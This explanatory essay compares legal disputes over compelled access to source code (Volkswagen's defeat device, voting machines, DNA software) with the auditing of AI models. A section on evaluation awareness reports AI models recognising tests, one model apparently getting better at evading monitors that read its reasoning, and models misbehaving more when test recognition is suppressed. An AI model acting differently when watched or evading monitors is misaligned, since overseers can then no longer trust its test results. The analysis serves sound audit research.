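# What past disputes over compelled source-code access teach about auditing AI models

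## Source code, model weights and the power to inspect them

Compelled access is inspection that a public authority or a court can require against the owner's wishes. Officials began to seek it for software as programs took over work that people could once watch, such as counting votes, controlling a car's exhaust, placing orders on an exchange, and linking a suspect to a trace of DNA. The companies that wrote the programs often objected because part of their code's value lay in competitors not having it.

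The same dispute has now begun over artificial intelligence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies that give more access usually do so under private contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Whether a regulator should be able to demand more access depends partly on what there is to inspect.

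### Code, binaries and weights

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write to create a program. The source code of a bank's loan-screening program might include the line `if income < 20000: reject()`. Anyone who knows a little programming can see that this line rejects applicants with incomes below 20,000, and can ask who chose that threshold.

Another program translates that text into a binary, the machine-readable form that the processor runs. Engineers call the binary firmware when it is stored in a device such as a voting machine or an engine controller. On a common type of processor, the comparison with 20,000 becomes the five bytes 3D 20 4E 00 00. The binary still contains the rule (20 4E is 20,000 in hexadecimal, with the low byte first), but the names and the programmers' comments are usually gone, so a specialist has to work out the meaning from the bytes.

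Model weights are the numbers that determine what an AI model does. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. A tiny model trained on the bank's past decisions might have just two weights, 0.4 and −8. It would multiply the applicant's income in thousands by 0.4, subtract 8, and reject the application if the result was below zero. An inspector could work out by hand that the threshold is an income of 20,000. A large language model, however, has billions of weights arranged in layers, with each layer's results feeding into the next. A single behaviour typically depends on a vast number of weights, and each weight affects many behaviours, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from reading them.

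The source code that runs a model also does not show whether the model is dangerous, because it would perform the same operations, mostly multiplication and addition, for a harmless one. The training code is more informative, since it records how the developers produced the weights, but it does not contain the weights themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classes source code as "outside the box", along with documentation and training data, because it gives information about the model's background.

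Weights are useful to an inspector mainly for experiments. The inspector can record the model's internal activity while it handles a question, or compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Training the model further can also bring out an ability that the developer had suppressed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed entirely.

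Ordinary code can also be hard to read. Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company behind the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele, told a New Jersey court that the program had about 170,000 lines of code. He estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Perlin was arguing against disclosure, and a reviewer looking for a particular fault need not read every line, but reading even a tenth of the code at that rate would take most of a working year.

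### Levels of access

An inspector can receive very different things under the name of access.

| What the inspector gets | What it allows | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box testing) | Choosing inputs and judging the answers | Failures that the chosen inputs do not trigger |
| Documents and logs | Checking how the makers designed and tested the system, and how people have used it | Whether the system matches its documents |
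| Source code | In ordinary software, finding rules and mistakes; for a model, seeing how the developers trained it | For a model, what the training produced |
| Weights (part of white-box access) | Measuring internal activity and gradients, given the means to run the model | The instructions, tools and filters around the model in the finished product |
| The ability to run and modify the system | Recreating an incident, switching off filters, retraining the model, testing altered code | How the owner uses the system day to day, without logs |

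Having one of these kinds of access does not guarantee having the others. The defence expert in the New Jersey case complained, among other things, of being allowed to read the source code but not run it. Someone may also have a model's weights but lack the computers to use them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure among the things that an AI company has and its challenger usually lacks. It also argues that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, fuller documentation, with enough computing power for systematic tests, can partly make up for not seeing inside the model.

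The usual labels are a poor guide to what an inspector will receive. "Black-box access" means much the same to everyone, but definitions of "grey-box access" differ. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator cannot see the internals and works from usage logs, the prompts in force and records of the tools the model called. Sources also classify the right to retrain a model on the inspector's own data differently. Charnock and colleagues list it under grey-box access, while the table in Casper and colleagues has it only under white-box access and a close variant. If a law promised "grey-box access", the two parties could sincerely understand it differently, so a list of the items to be provided would be safer.

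At present, outside researchers often have access only to a model's outputs, while a developer's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). But outsiders, like ordinary users, have the advantage of seeing behaviour in real use that may never come up in a controlled test. Outside testers can also be short of time. Two outside organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 had less than a week, as Charnock and colleagues note.

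### The legal terms

Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, information is a trade secret if it is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it draws economic value from being secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers nearly every kind of business and technical information, including "programs, or codes". These definitions seem to cover model weights that a company keeps secret, but not weights it has published. Trade-secret status does not by itself prevent a court from ordering access. The New Jersey judges accepted that TrueAllele's source code was a trade secret and ordered access to it anyway.

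A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence. The recipient can contest it before a judge, who may narrow it or throw it out. A protective order is a court order that lets named people see confidential material under set conditions. It might require them to use the material only for that case, and bar anyone with a stake in a competing product from seeing it.

### Four disputes

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed requiring certain automated trading firms to register with it and produce their source code on request, without a subpoena. Opponents attacked the idea in comment letters, and a 2016 revision did not win them over. The commission dropped the plan in June 2020 by three votes to two. It also decided not to pursue rules that would compel firms to divulge source code without a subpoena (*Regulation Automated Trading;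 Withdrawal*, 2020).

US and Californian emissions regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen why its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They pressed more for an explanation than for the code itself. The company gave other reasons until September 2015, when it admitted that the cars had a defeat device, a feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving. It pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

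In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, ordered a review of the state's voting systems and told the manufacturers to supply working machines and source code. Election Systems and Software (ES&S) received written notice in March but did not deliver everything until June 26, too late for the review, according to the California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*. Bowen withdrew approval of its InkaVote Plus system in August for failure to cooperate, had it reviewed separately, and approved it with conditions the following January. Bowen's spokeswoman said that only ES&S had been late, but the Los Angeles County clerk said that two other manufacturers, Diebold and Hart InterCivic, had also missed the deadline and were not penalized (electionline, 2007). The systems in the main review lost their approval and regained it with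 new conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*.

Corey Pickett, charged with a murder in Jersey City, asked to see TrueAllele's source code because the prosecution relied on the program to connect him to a gun and a ski mask. The prosecution and the program's maker, Cybergenetics, would allow inspection only on terms that the defence considered unworkable, and the trial judge refused Pickett's request. In February 2021, New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed and held that Pickett was entitled to the code under a protective order. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

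### Cheating, and everything else

These cases differ mainly in what people feared. In the Volkswagen case, it was deliberate cheating. The fears in the other cases did not depend on anyone at the company being dishonest. According to the California Secretary of State's account of the review, California wanted to know whether its voting machines were secure and accurate enough to deserve public confidence. Pickett's side argued that programmers make mistakes and that nobody outside Cybergenetics had looked for them. In trading, the fear was market disruption. Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who voted against dropping the CFTC's plan, cited Knight Capital, a securities firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error.

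An inspector who is concerned only about honest mistakes can rely on the maker's documents, test records and engineers, because the maker presumably wants to find any mistakes too. If the maker may be cheating, the inspector cannot rely on these sources and needs evidence the maker did not prepare.

Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into a four-step scale for AI audits. At the lower steps, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top step. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest steps are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors cannot currently deliver an audit that has to assume the developer is dishonest.

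### Where the comparison fails

A conventional program does what somebody wrote, even when the writer did not foresee the consequences. If reviewers find code that recognises an official test, they can ask who put it there and why. A model can pick up a behaviour during training that nobody wrote or wanted. Reviewers who found such a behaviour could infer little about anyone's intentions, and there may be no line of code that developers could delete to remove it.

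A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it. A company typically gives its model standing instructions (the system prompt), and may add tools such as web search and software that lets it work through a task in many steps. Charnock and colleagues point out that this surrounding software can change performance significantly without any change to the model. A refusal to answer a dangerous question might come from the system prompt, and would then disappear under a different prompt. Conventional software has settings too, but the weights alone leave much more of an AI product's behaviour undetermined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software and its users change.

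Theft is another risk. Source code can leak, and a rival who obtains all of it may be able to rebuild the program. Losing model weights is a more complete loss, because training is the expensive part and whoever copies the weights can run the finished model on their own computers, without the company's filters and monitoring. (Developers who publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, have already accepted this.) Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which inspectors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, these inspectors can do everything that full white-box access allows except make a copy. Charnock and colleagues think outside evaluators are unlikely to leak models, but they caution that someone who can observe a model's internal activity and gradients might reconstruct parts of it, possibly even the weights.

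## Deciding whether outside tests suffice when a maker may cheat

Testing a product from the outside requires no access to its maker's secrets, so a regulator considering a demand for access should first ask whether outside tests would be enough. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official US emissions tests while emitting up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The evidence that exposed them came from a different outside test, which the company had not prepared for.

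### How the software recognised a test

US regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car has to follow a speed profile, which sets its speed for each second of the test. The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city route with frequent stops, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish the profiles so that anyone can repeat a test and every maker faces the same one, but this also allows a maker to store the profile in the car.

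Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how Volkswagen's software used these profiles. The German supplier Bosch made the engine controllers, and its documentation describes a variable called the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. A value of 1 meant that the car might be on a test, and 0 meant normal driving. The controller set the value as follows:

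1. When the engine started, the controller checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all four were within limits, it set the condition to 1. The limits were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures in one version) that almost any start qualified.
2. Once the car had exceeded a certain speed, the controller began to count the time. It also kept track of the distance covered.
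3. The controller held several pairs of curves that gave distance against time. Each pair enclosed the course of one or more official tests, with a lower curve for the shortest acceptable distance at each moment and an upper curve for the longest.
4. If the distance ever fell outside a pair of curves, the controller ruled out that pair for the rest of the drive.
5. When it had ruled out every pair, it set the condition to 0 and the engine changed to its settings for normal driving.

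A few other events, such as enough engine revolutions, could also cancel the condition. Among the versions that Contag and colleagues had, the curves first appear in May 2007. A version documented in 2009 has seven pairs of curves.

Here is one check, with invented curves. Suppose that the lower curve for the city test passes through 4.8 km at 500 seconds and 6.0 km at 700 seconds, and the upper curve through 6.4 km and 7.6 km at the same times. The controller stores only a few points and draws straight lines between them, so the limits at 600 seconds are:

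lower limit = 4.8 + (100 ÷ 200) × (6.0 − 4.8) = 5.4 km

upper limit = 6.4 + (100 ÷ 200) × (7.6 − 6.4) = 7.0 km

In 600 seconds, a car moving at the average speed of the FTP-75 city test, 34.12 km/h, would cover 5.7 km, and the controller would keep treating the drive as a possible test. A car on a motorway at a steady 100 km/h would cover 16.7 km in that time, and a car in a traffic jam at 15 km/h only 2.5 km. In both cases the controller would rule out the city test, probably well before 600 seconds.

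The check did not have to be very accurate. If someone's commute resembled the city test, the car would run clean for longer than Volkswagen intended. The company mainly needed to keep the car from changing to the road settings during an official test. This was unlikely because the controller kept the test settings until the drive ruled out a test.

Many parts of the engine software used the acoustic condition to choose between two sets of numbers, some governing fuel injection and others governing exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which loads the car's particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that the filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the standard was 120,000. Volkswagen therefore had a reason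 to reduce the load on the filter.

The larger 3.0-litre engines had a different device. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, designed it so that whenever the car was not on a test, it reduced the dose of a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The lower dose allowed a smaller tank, which left more boot space, and let the car go further between services. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of 2017 gives these details in a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true.

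### Fiat's timer

The diesel Fiat 500X had the same type of Bosch controller, but Contag and colleagues found a timer in its software rather than the acoustic condition or the curves.

The car's catalyst traps nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds, and then the engine has to run on extra fuel for 2 to 10 seconds to clean it. Cleaning the catalyst less often saves fuel but releases more nitrogen oxides. The software had two sets of rules for starting a cleaning, which the documentation labels "homologation cycle" (homologation is official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, and only until the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, only the real-driving rules applied, and cleanings became less frequent.

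The American city test lasts 277 seconds longer than the timer in Fiat's car, so the timer would have run out before the test ended. But Fiat sold the car in Europe, where the official test took about 20 minutes and ended before the timer ran out.

Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesel vehicles had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues wrote their paper. A timer does not, strictly speaking, detect anything, so a law that prohibited only "detecting a test" might not cover one. The US definition of a defeat device is safer because it depends on the effect in normal driving, though it exempts some features, such as those that protect the engine from damage.

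### What the makers had to disclose

Before selling a car in the United States, a maker had to apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate. According to the Justice Department's statement of facts, the application had to include the results of the official tests, a description of the engine and its emission controls, and a detailed description of every "auxiliary emission control device", which is any element of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and adjusts the emission controls in response. The maker also had to justify each device. Volkswagen's acoustic condition clearly fell within this rule, but the company left it out of its application.

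Source code is not among the required items mentioned in the statement of facts, or in the description of the application in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog. Regulators do not seem to have had the code when they certified the cars. The EPA told the auditors that it missed the fraud because diesels were a very small share of cars and did not seem to merit extraordinary oversight, and because Volkswagen had not disclosed the software feature. The agency also said that it relied on the standard tests and could not detect a device this sophisticated.

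The regulators thus had two safeguards, a test and a written description, but both depended on an honest maker.

Regulators also had some warning. The Inspector General lists defeat-device cases going back to 1973, including one from 1974 in which Volkswagen failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In the early 1990s, some General Motors cars used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, and the official test missed it because testers left the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine. The Inspector General also notes that a defeat device can result from poor design or a failure to understand how the engine and emission controls interact, not only from deliberate fraud.

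Even if regulators had demanded source code, they might have asked the wrong company. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that car makers wrote any of the code in these controllers. Bosch wrote it, and each car maker filled in numbers such as the points on the curves. A reviewer who had Bosch's code without Volkswagen's numbers could have seen that the controller was able to compare a drive with stored curves, but not which tests the curves matched or whether Volkswagen was using them.

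### How the cheating came to light

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, measured the exhaust of three diesel vehicles on the road. Two of the vehicles, both Volkswagens with 2.0-litre engines, emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official tests.

The measurements did not show what caused the difference. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the statement of facts, Volkswagen supervisors decided to conceal the device "while appearing to cooperate". In October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues had caused the difference. The company also offered repairs that did not address the real cause.

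The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Volkswagen's supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at the next meeting. But on August 19, 2015, an employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. The company formally admitted to using a defeat device on September 3. The two agencies announced the violation two weeks later and, in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credited the university's measurements with prompting their investigation.

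The road test started the case, but getting the explanation took about a year and a half, the threat to withhold a certificate, and one employee who disobeyed instructions. Nobody knows how long the false answers would have lasted if the employee had obeyed.

The 3.0-litre engines show more clearly how little questions alone can achieve. In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen it would not approve the 2016 models with these engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that false assurance on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

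After Volkswagen's admission in September, CARB stopped relying on assurances and told all manufacturers on September 25 that it would begin screening their vehicles with new tests. It then ran an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg through driving cycles unlike the official ones. Both behaved like the cars for which Volkswagen had already admitted cheating, according to CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015), a letter to the company dated November 2, only 38 days after the notice to manufacturers. The EPA and Environment Canada had found similar evidence in a Touareg and a Porsche Cayenne.

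Volkswagen denied the finding the same day, saying that no software altered emissions "in a forbidden manner". On November 19 Audi admitted that the 3.0-litre cars had three undisclosed auxiliary devices and, when the EPA pressed, that one was a defeat device. According to CARB, company officials also told the regulators that the problem affected all 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016. The regulators' letter had covered only model years 2014 to 2016, so they learned the full range from the maker. Audi did not concede until July 2016 that parts of a second device also met the legal definition of a defeat device.

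### Searching the firmware

Contag and colleagues worked without help from Volkswagen or Bosch. They got firmware from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engine software. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's technical documentation. The researchers could not be certain that these documents were genuine, but they checked that important parts, including the acoustic condition, matched the firmware. "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view," one of them, Kirill Levchenko, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017).

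Finding it still took a year-long investigation, which built on earlier work by Daniel Lange and team member Felix Domke. The diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document, and the condition's name suggests that it concerns engine noise. A reviewer with no particular suspicion could easily have passed over it.

Once the team understood the device, they wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for it in other firmware. Bosch's software has a standard function for reading a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff finds this function and every place the binary uses it. It then looks for two uses that take the same time as input, read different curves, and lead to a check that a third quantity lies between the two results. In Volkswagen's device, the third quantity was the distance driven. CurveDiff extracts the curves, converts the speeds in the published tests into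 distances, and compares them with the curves. It ignores the last tenth of each test because some of Volkswagen's curves ended early, at a point when changing the settings would probably no longer affect the measured emissions.

The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, each a copy of the software for one version of a controller. It successfully analysed 924, while 20 exceeded a seven-minute time limit and 19 failed during translation from binary into readable instructions. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 images, or 44% of those analysed. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active. In the other 73, someone had turned the check off by setting the curves so that no drive could match them. A successful analysis took 105 seconds on average, which the researchers estimate is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer.

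They also tried to find out whether the check had any effect. The acoustic condition could alter exhaust gas recirculation in at least 268 images, and they confirmed from the stored numbers that it did in 247 of those.

The firmware also showed how the device had developed. Four images for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released in December 2014, had ten profiles. The curves for the last three were looser, and one pair was loose enough to fit ten different official tests. Such curves would also fit a lot of ordinary driving, so for these profiles the software also checked the steering, since a car on a dynamometer has no corners to turn. The controller ruled a profile out if the steering wheel was more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for more than a second.

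The statement of facts explains why Volkswagen wanted this. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during normal driving, which overstressed the exhaust system. They decided to have the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode when they detected a test, using the steering wheel to make detection more reliable. A supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013. Volkswagen later added it to cars already on the road through a software update, and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

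This is some of the best evidence of intent in the case, but only part of it comes from code. Curves that closely follow official tests are hard to explain innocently, and the steering check makes it harder. The evidence of who approved the device and what they knew comes from the statement of facts, not the code. The statement describes a November 2006 meeting where a supervisor heard how the device worked, decided to go ahead, and in effect told the staff not to get caught.

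CurveDiff's results also show less than the totals may suggest. The program searched for a pattern that people had already found by hand, in cars whose maker had confessed. It was not designed to find Fiat's timer, and it could miss a device that followed speed or torque instead of distance, or one whose parts were spread over several functions. The 518 images in which it found nothing may therefore contain other kinds of device. The team also collected whatever firmware it could get, so 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen's cars that cheated.

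### Would better tests have been enough?

Contag and colleagues argue that a software defeat device is "nearly impossible" to discover through black-box testing. This is true when the maker can predict the test, but a regulator may not need the code because it can change the test.

Quite simple changes to the test would have caught both companies. A tester could have run the Fiat for 40 minutes. The Volkswagen would have switched to its road settings on any drive that differed enough from all the stored profiles. This would still have worked after Volkswagen reversed the default in 2013, because a car that starts in road mode stays there if it does not recognise the test.

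The EPA has since adopted this approach. It kept the standard tests, which allow fair comparisons between makers, and added "special testing", which uses variations on the standard cycles, entirely new cycles, and portable equipment that measures exhaust on the road. Chris Grundler, the agency's director of transportation and air quality, told Congress in October 2015, "We're going to be unpredictable" (The Washington Times, 2015). In 2018 the EPA Office of Inspector General judged the new controls effective and reported that the EPA had used them to catch violations by other manufacturers. This is good evidence that the controls work, although such an audit cannot establish how many devices the new tests missed.

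Unpredictable tests may well be enough for a regulator who only has to decide whether a product may go on sale. If a car's emissions are far too high on the road and the maker cannot explain why, the regulator can refuse the certificate without knowing the reason. The threat of refusal seems to have influenced Volkswagen more than a year of questions did.

Code is more useful when a regulator has to prove fraud, order a recall or assess a repair. To punish a company for fraud, the regulator needs evidence that the behaviour was deliberate, which high emissions alone do not provide. To order a recall, it needs to know which models are affected, and for the 3.0-litre engines regulators relied on a company that had repeatedly lied to them. CurveDiff could check hundreds of software versions in the time a laboratory would need to test a few cars. Knowing how the cheating works also helps a regulator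 judge whether a proposed repair would stop it. Volkswagen presented one update as an improvement, but it made the defeat device more precise.

Access to the code in 2014 would probably have shortened the case, but getting the binary does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since outside researchers later got Volkswagen firmware from the company's own repair website. Bosch's documentation and people able to read the firmware would have been harder to find. The power to demand the documentation and question the engineers who wrote the software might have been more useful than the power to demand the source code alone.

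Regulators of other products could reasonably follow the order of events in the Volkswagen case. A regulator who suspects cheating can begin with tests that the maker cannot predict. If the tests reveal a difference that the maker cannot explain, the regulator has a specific reason to demand the code and knows roughly what to look for. Reading every maker's code in advance would take far more work, and reviewers would have to search thousands of pages for something that may have a harmless-sounding name.

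Unpredictable tests work only if the product cannot tell them from normal use. Volkswagen's software checked for a short list of tests, which did not include driving on a public road. A product that could recognise tests in general would be harder to catch.

### AI models that recognise tests

Some AI models can do this to a degree. Researchers call the ability evaluation awareness, and they have measured it in several ways.

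The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

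Developers also look for unprompted signs that a model is aware of being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. In November 2026, OpenAI published its safety test results for GPT-6.2 Astra in a system card and reported more signs of this awareness than in the model's predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI also reported in the card that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

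None of this amounts to a defeat device, which Contag and colleagues divide into a part that recognises the test and a part that changes the behaviour. Most measurements of evaluation awareness concern only the first part, and a model might recognise a test yet act as it would have anyway. Some evidence on the second part comes from Anthropic's researchers, who suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that good results can depend partly on the model recognising the test, though it does not show how large the effect is in ordinary use.

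The remedy that worked on Volkswagen is weaker against a language model, which does not rely on a fixed list of tests. The model can respond to anything in the text that seems artificial, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left conveniently in view, and a new test may still have these features. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but it does not make them look like real work.

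The nearest equivalent of a road test is a record of what the model does for real users. An inspector could compare such records with the model's test results, or build new tests from real tasks, if the developer and the privacy rules allow it. This should work for common behaviour, but it will not work for rare and dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage by a model that controls important systems, because waiting for a real example would be too dangerous. Inspectors have to invent those situations, and a capable model may notice that they are invented. For such behaviour, the argument for examining the model's internals is stronger than the argument for reading Volkswagen's code was.

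The comparison also fails in a more basic way, because training could produce the equivalent of Volkswagen's device in an AI model without any engineer writing it. This could happen because behaving better on recognised tests scored well. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's device, and a supervisor approved it. The device stored the result of its test check in a single variable, and its code was regular enough that a program could search for it in hundreds of files.

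Volkswagen's engineers knew the answers to CARB's questions, but an AI developer could answer every question honestly and still be wrong about its own model. A regulator should therefore use unpredictable tests even on developers it trusts.

The American rule on defeat devices handles this fairly well, because it depends on what a feature does in normal use and not on why it is there. A rule for AI could similarly require developers to look for differences between how a model behaves in tests and in use, and to disclose and explain any they find, whether or not anyone intended them.

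## Deciding whether validation studies can replace code review

A maker that will not show its code can instead offer validation studies, which test the finished system on cases where the testers already know the right answer. Court debates over what these studies prove have mainly involved DNA software, where the fear is an honest mistake rather than a hidden device like Volkswagen's. The road tests exposed Volkswagen because anyone could compare the emissions with the legal limit. But nobody knows in advance what number a DNA program should report for a crime-scene sample, so a wrong number can easily go unnoticed.

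### What DNA-mixture software computes

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of standard locations on the chromosomes. At each location a person has two alleles, one from each parent. Analysts label an allele by how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats in it, so a person might be "12, 13" at one location. The laboratory's equipment shows the alleles in a sample as peaks, and more DNA produces a taller peak. If a location has more than two alleles, the sample probably contains DNA from more than one person, and the analyst has to work out which alleles belong together, which is often too difficult to do by hand.

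TrueAllele and its main competitor, STRmix, which government scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed, try out a huge number of possible combinations and calculate how well each one explains the peaks. They then report a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of these peaks if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

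This calculation for one location uses invented numbers. A swab from a gun contains DNA from two people. One is the gun's owner, who is 11, 12. The peaks are at 11, 12 and 13, so the other person must have a 13 and could be 11, 13; 12, 13; or 13, 13. The suspect is 12, 13. The peak at 12 is taller than the owner's DNA would explain, so the program gives 12, 13 a score of 0.8 and the other two possibilities 0.1 each. If each of these alleles has a frequency of 10% in the population, 2% of people are 12, 13 (2 × 0.1 × 0.1), another 2% are 11, 13, and 1% are 13, 13.

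LR = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.8 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 42

The peaks are 42 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a random person did. The odds that he contributed depend on the other evidence as well as this ratio. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, the DNA would raise them to 42 to 1,000, a probability of about 4%. Real programs combine results from many locations, which is how they reach ratios in the trillions.

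A program can go wrong because its method is unsound or because it fails to carry out a sound method. The method would be unsound if, for instance, it gave too much weight to tall peaks and used 0.8 where it should have used 0.5. A coding mistake, on the other hand, might make the program skip the last two terms in the brackets and report 0.8 ÷ 0.016 = 50. That result looks plausible and still points to the suspect. If the same mistake occurred at 20 similar locations, the final ratio would be about 31 times too high.

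### Errors in three programs

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the Alcotest, a machine that measures alcohol in drivers' breath. Experts for both sides examined its source code, and some called it "littered with thousands of programming errors", a description repeated in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Lerer, 2025), a brief that New Jersey's public defender filed in a later case. One error affected drivers who gave a third breath sample because their first two differed too much. The program could then overrun the memory set aside for the readings and report a wrong final figure. The court still accepted the Alcotest as reliable, on conditions that included correcting this error and recalculating the results it affected. New Jersey later threw out thousands of breath tests, mostly because of human error and poor official oversight, which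 a code review would not have revealed.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse DNA mixtures. Nathan Adams, a systems engineer at a forensic consulting firm, reviewed its code for a federal case, *United States v. Johnson*. As Lerer recounts, Adams found an undisclosed modification that made the program behave differently from what its original validation study would lead a user to expect. The added code left some locations out of the calculation, which could move the likelihood ratio in either direction. The original study could not have caught the change, because the laboratory made it afterwards. The laboratory defended its results but switched to STRmix in 2017, and a federal judge made FST's code public that year.

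The errors in STRmix came to light differently. In February 2021 its developers published a rebuttal of several briefs from the Pickett case over TrueAllele's code. The briefs had used STRmix as an example of what can go wrong, citing a newspaper article that the New Jersey court also cited. The developers acknowledged 14 coding errors in released versions but said code review had found none of them (STRmix, 2021). People noticed three because the program gave odd results in use. The other 11 appeared when a user or the STRmix team recalculated the program's intermediate results separately and got different answers.

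One of the briefs claimed that an error had produced incorrect results in at least 60 criminal cases in Queensland, including a murder. The STRmix team replied that the laboratory had reissued its statements in 24 cases, all before the case was heard, and that the changes were minor. In some of the 24, the reported likelihood ratio did not change, because Australian laboratories report anything above 100 billion as 100 billion. The ratio in the murder case appears to have stayed the same.

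The rebuttal is persuasive about the murder case and shows that some of the briefs contained exaggerations. But the team gave no figures for the changes it called minor, and the laboratory had issued statements based on the faulty version before anyone noticed. The rebuttal also weakens the case for code review, because the team admits that outsiders had inspected STRmix's code three times by then without finding an error that affected its performance, although the team now knows that some were present.

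### Why a federal court did not require the code

Police in Pennsylvania found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his, so the police sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson asked for the software's source code and tried to have the evidence excluded. After losing on both points, he pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal. In March 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the decision to admit the evidence.

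The legal test was fairly lenient. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) explained that the government had to show that the method was probably reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, not that the result was correct. One factor is whether anyone can test the method. Bove reasoned that a laboratory can mix DNA from known people, run the program, and see whether it misses someone who contributed or includes someone who did not. The defence could have done this itself, because it had the algorithm, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the case and about 27,000 others, and a log of changes and bug fixes. In Bove's view, the source code only puts the algorithm into a programming language, and searching through it would have been a "fishing expedition".

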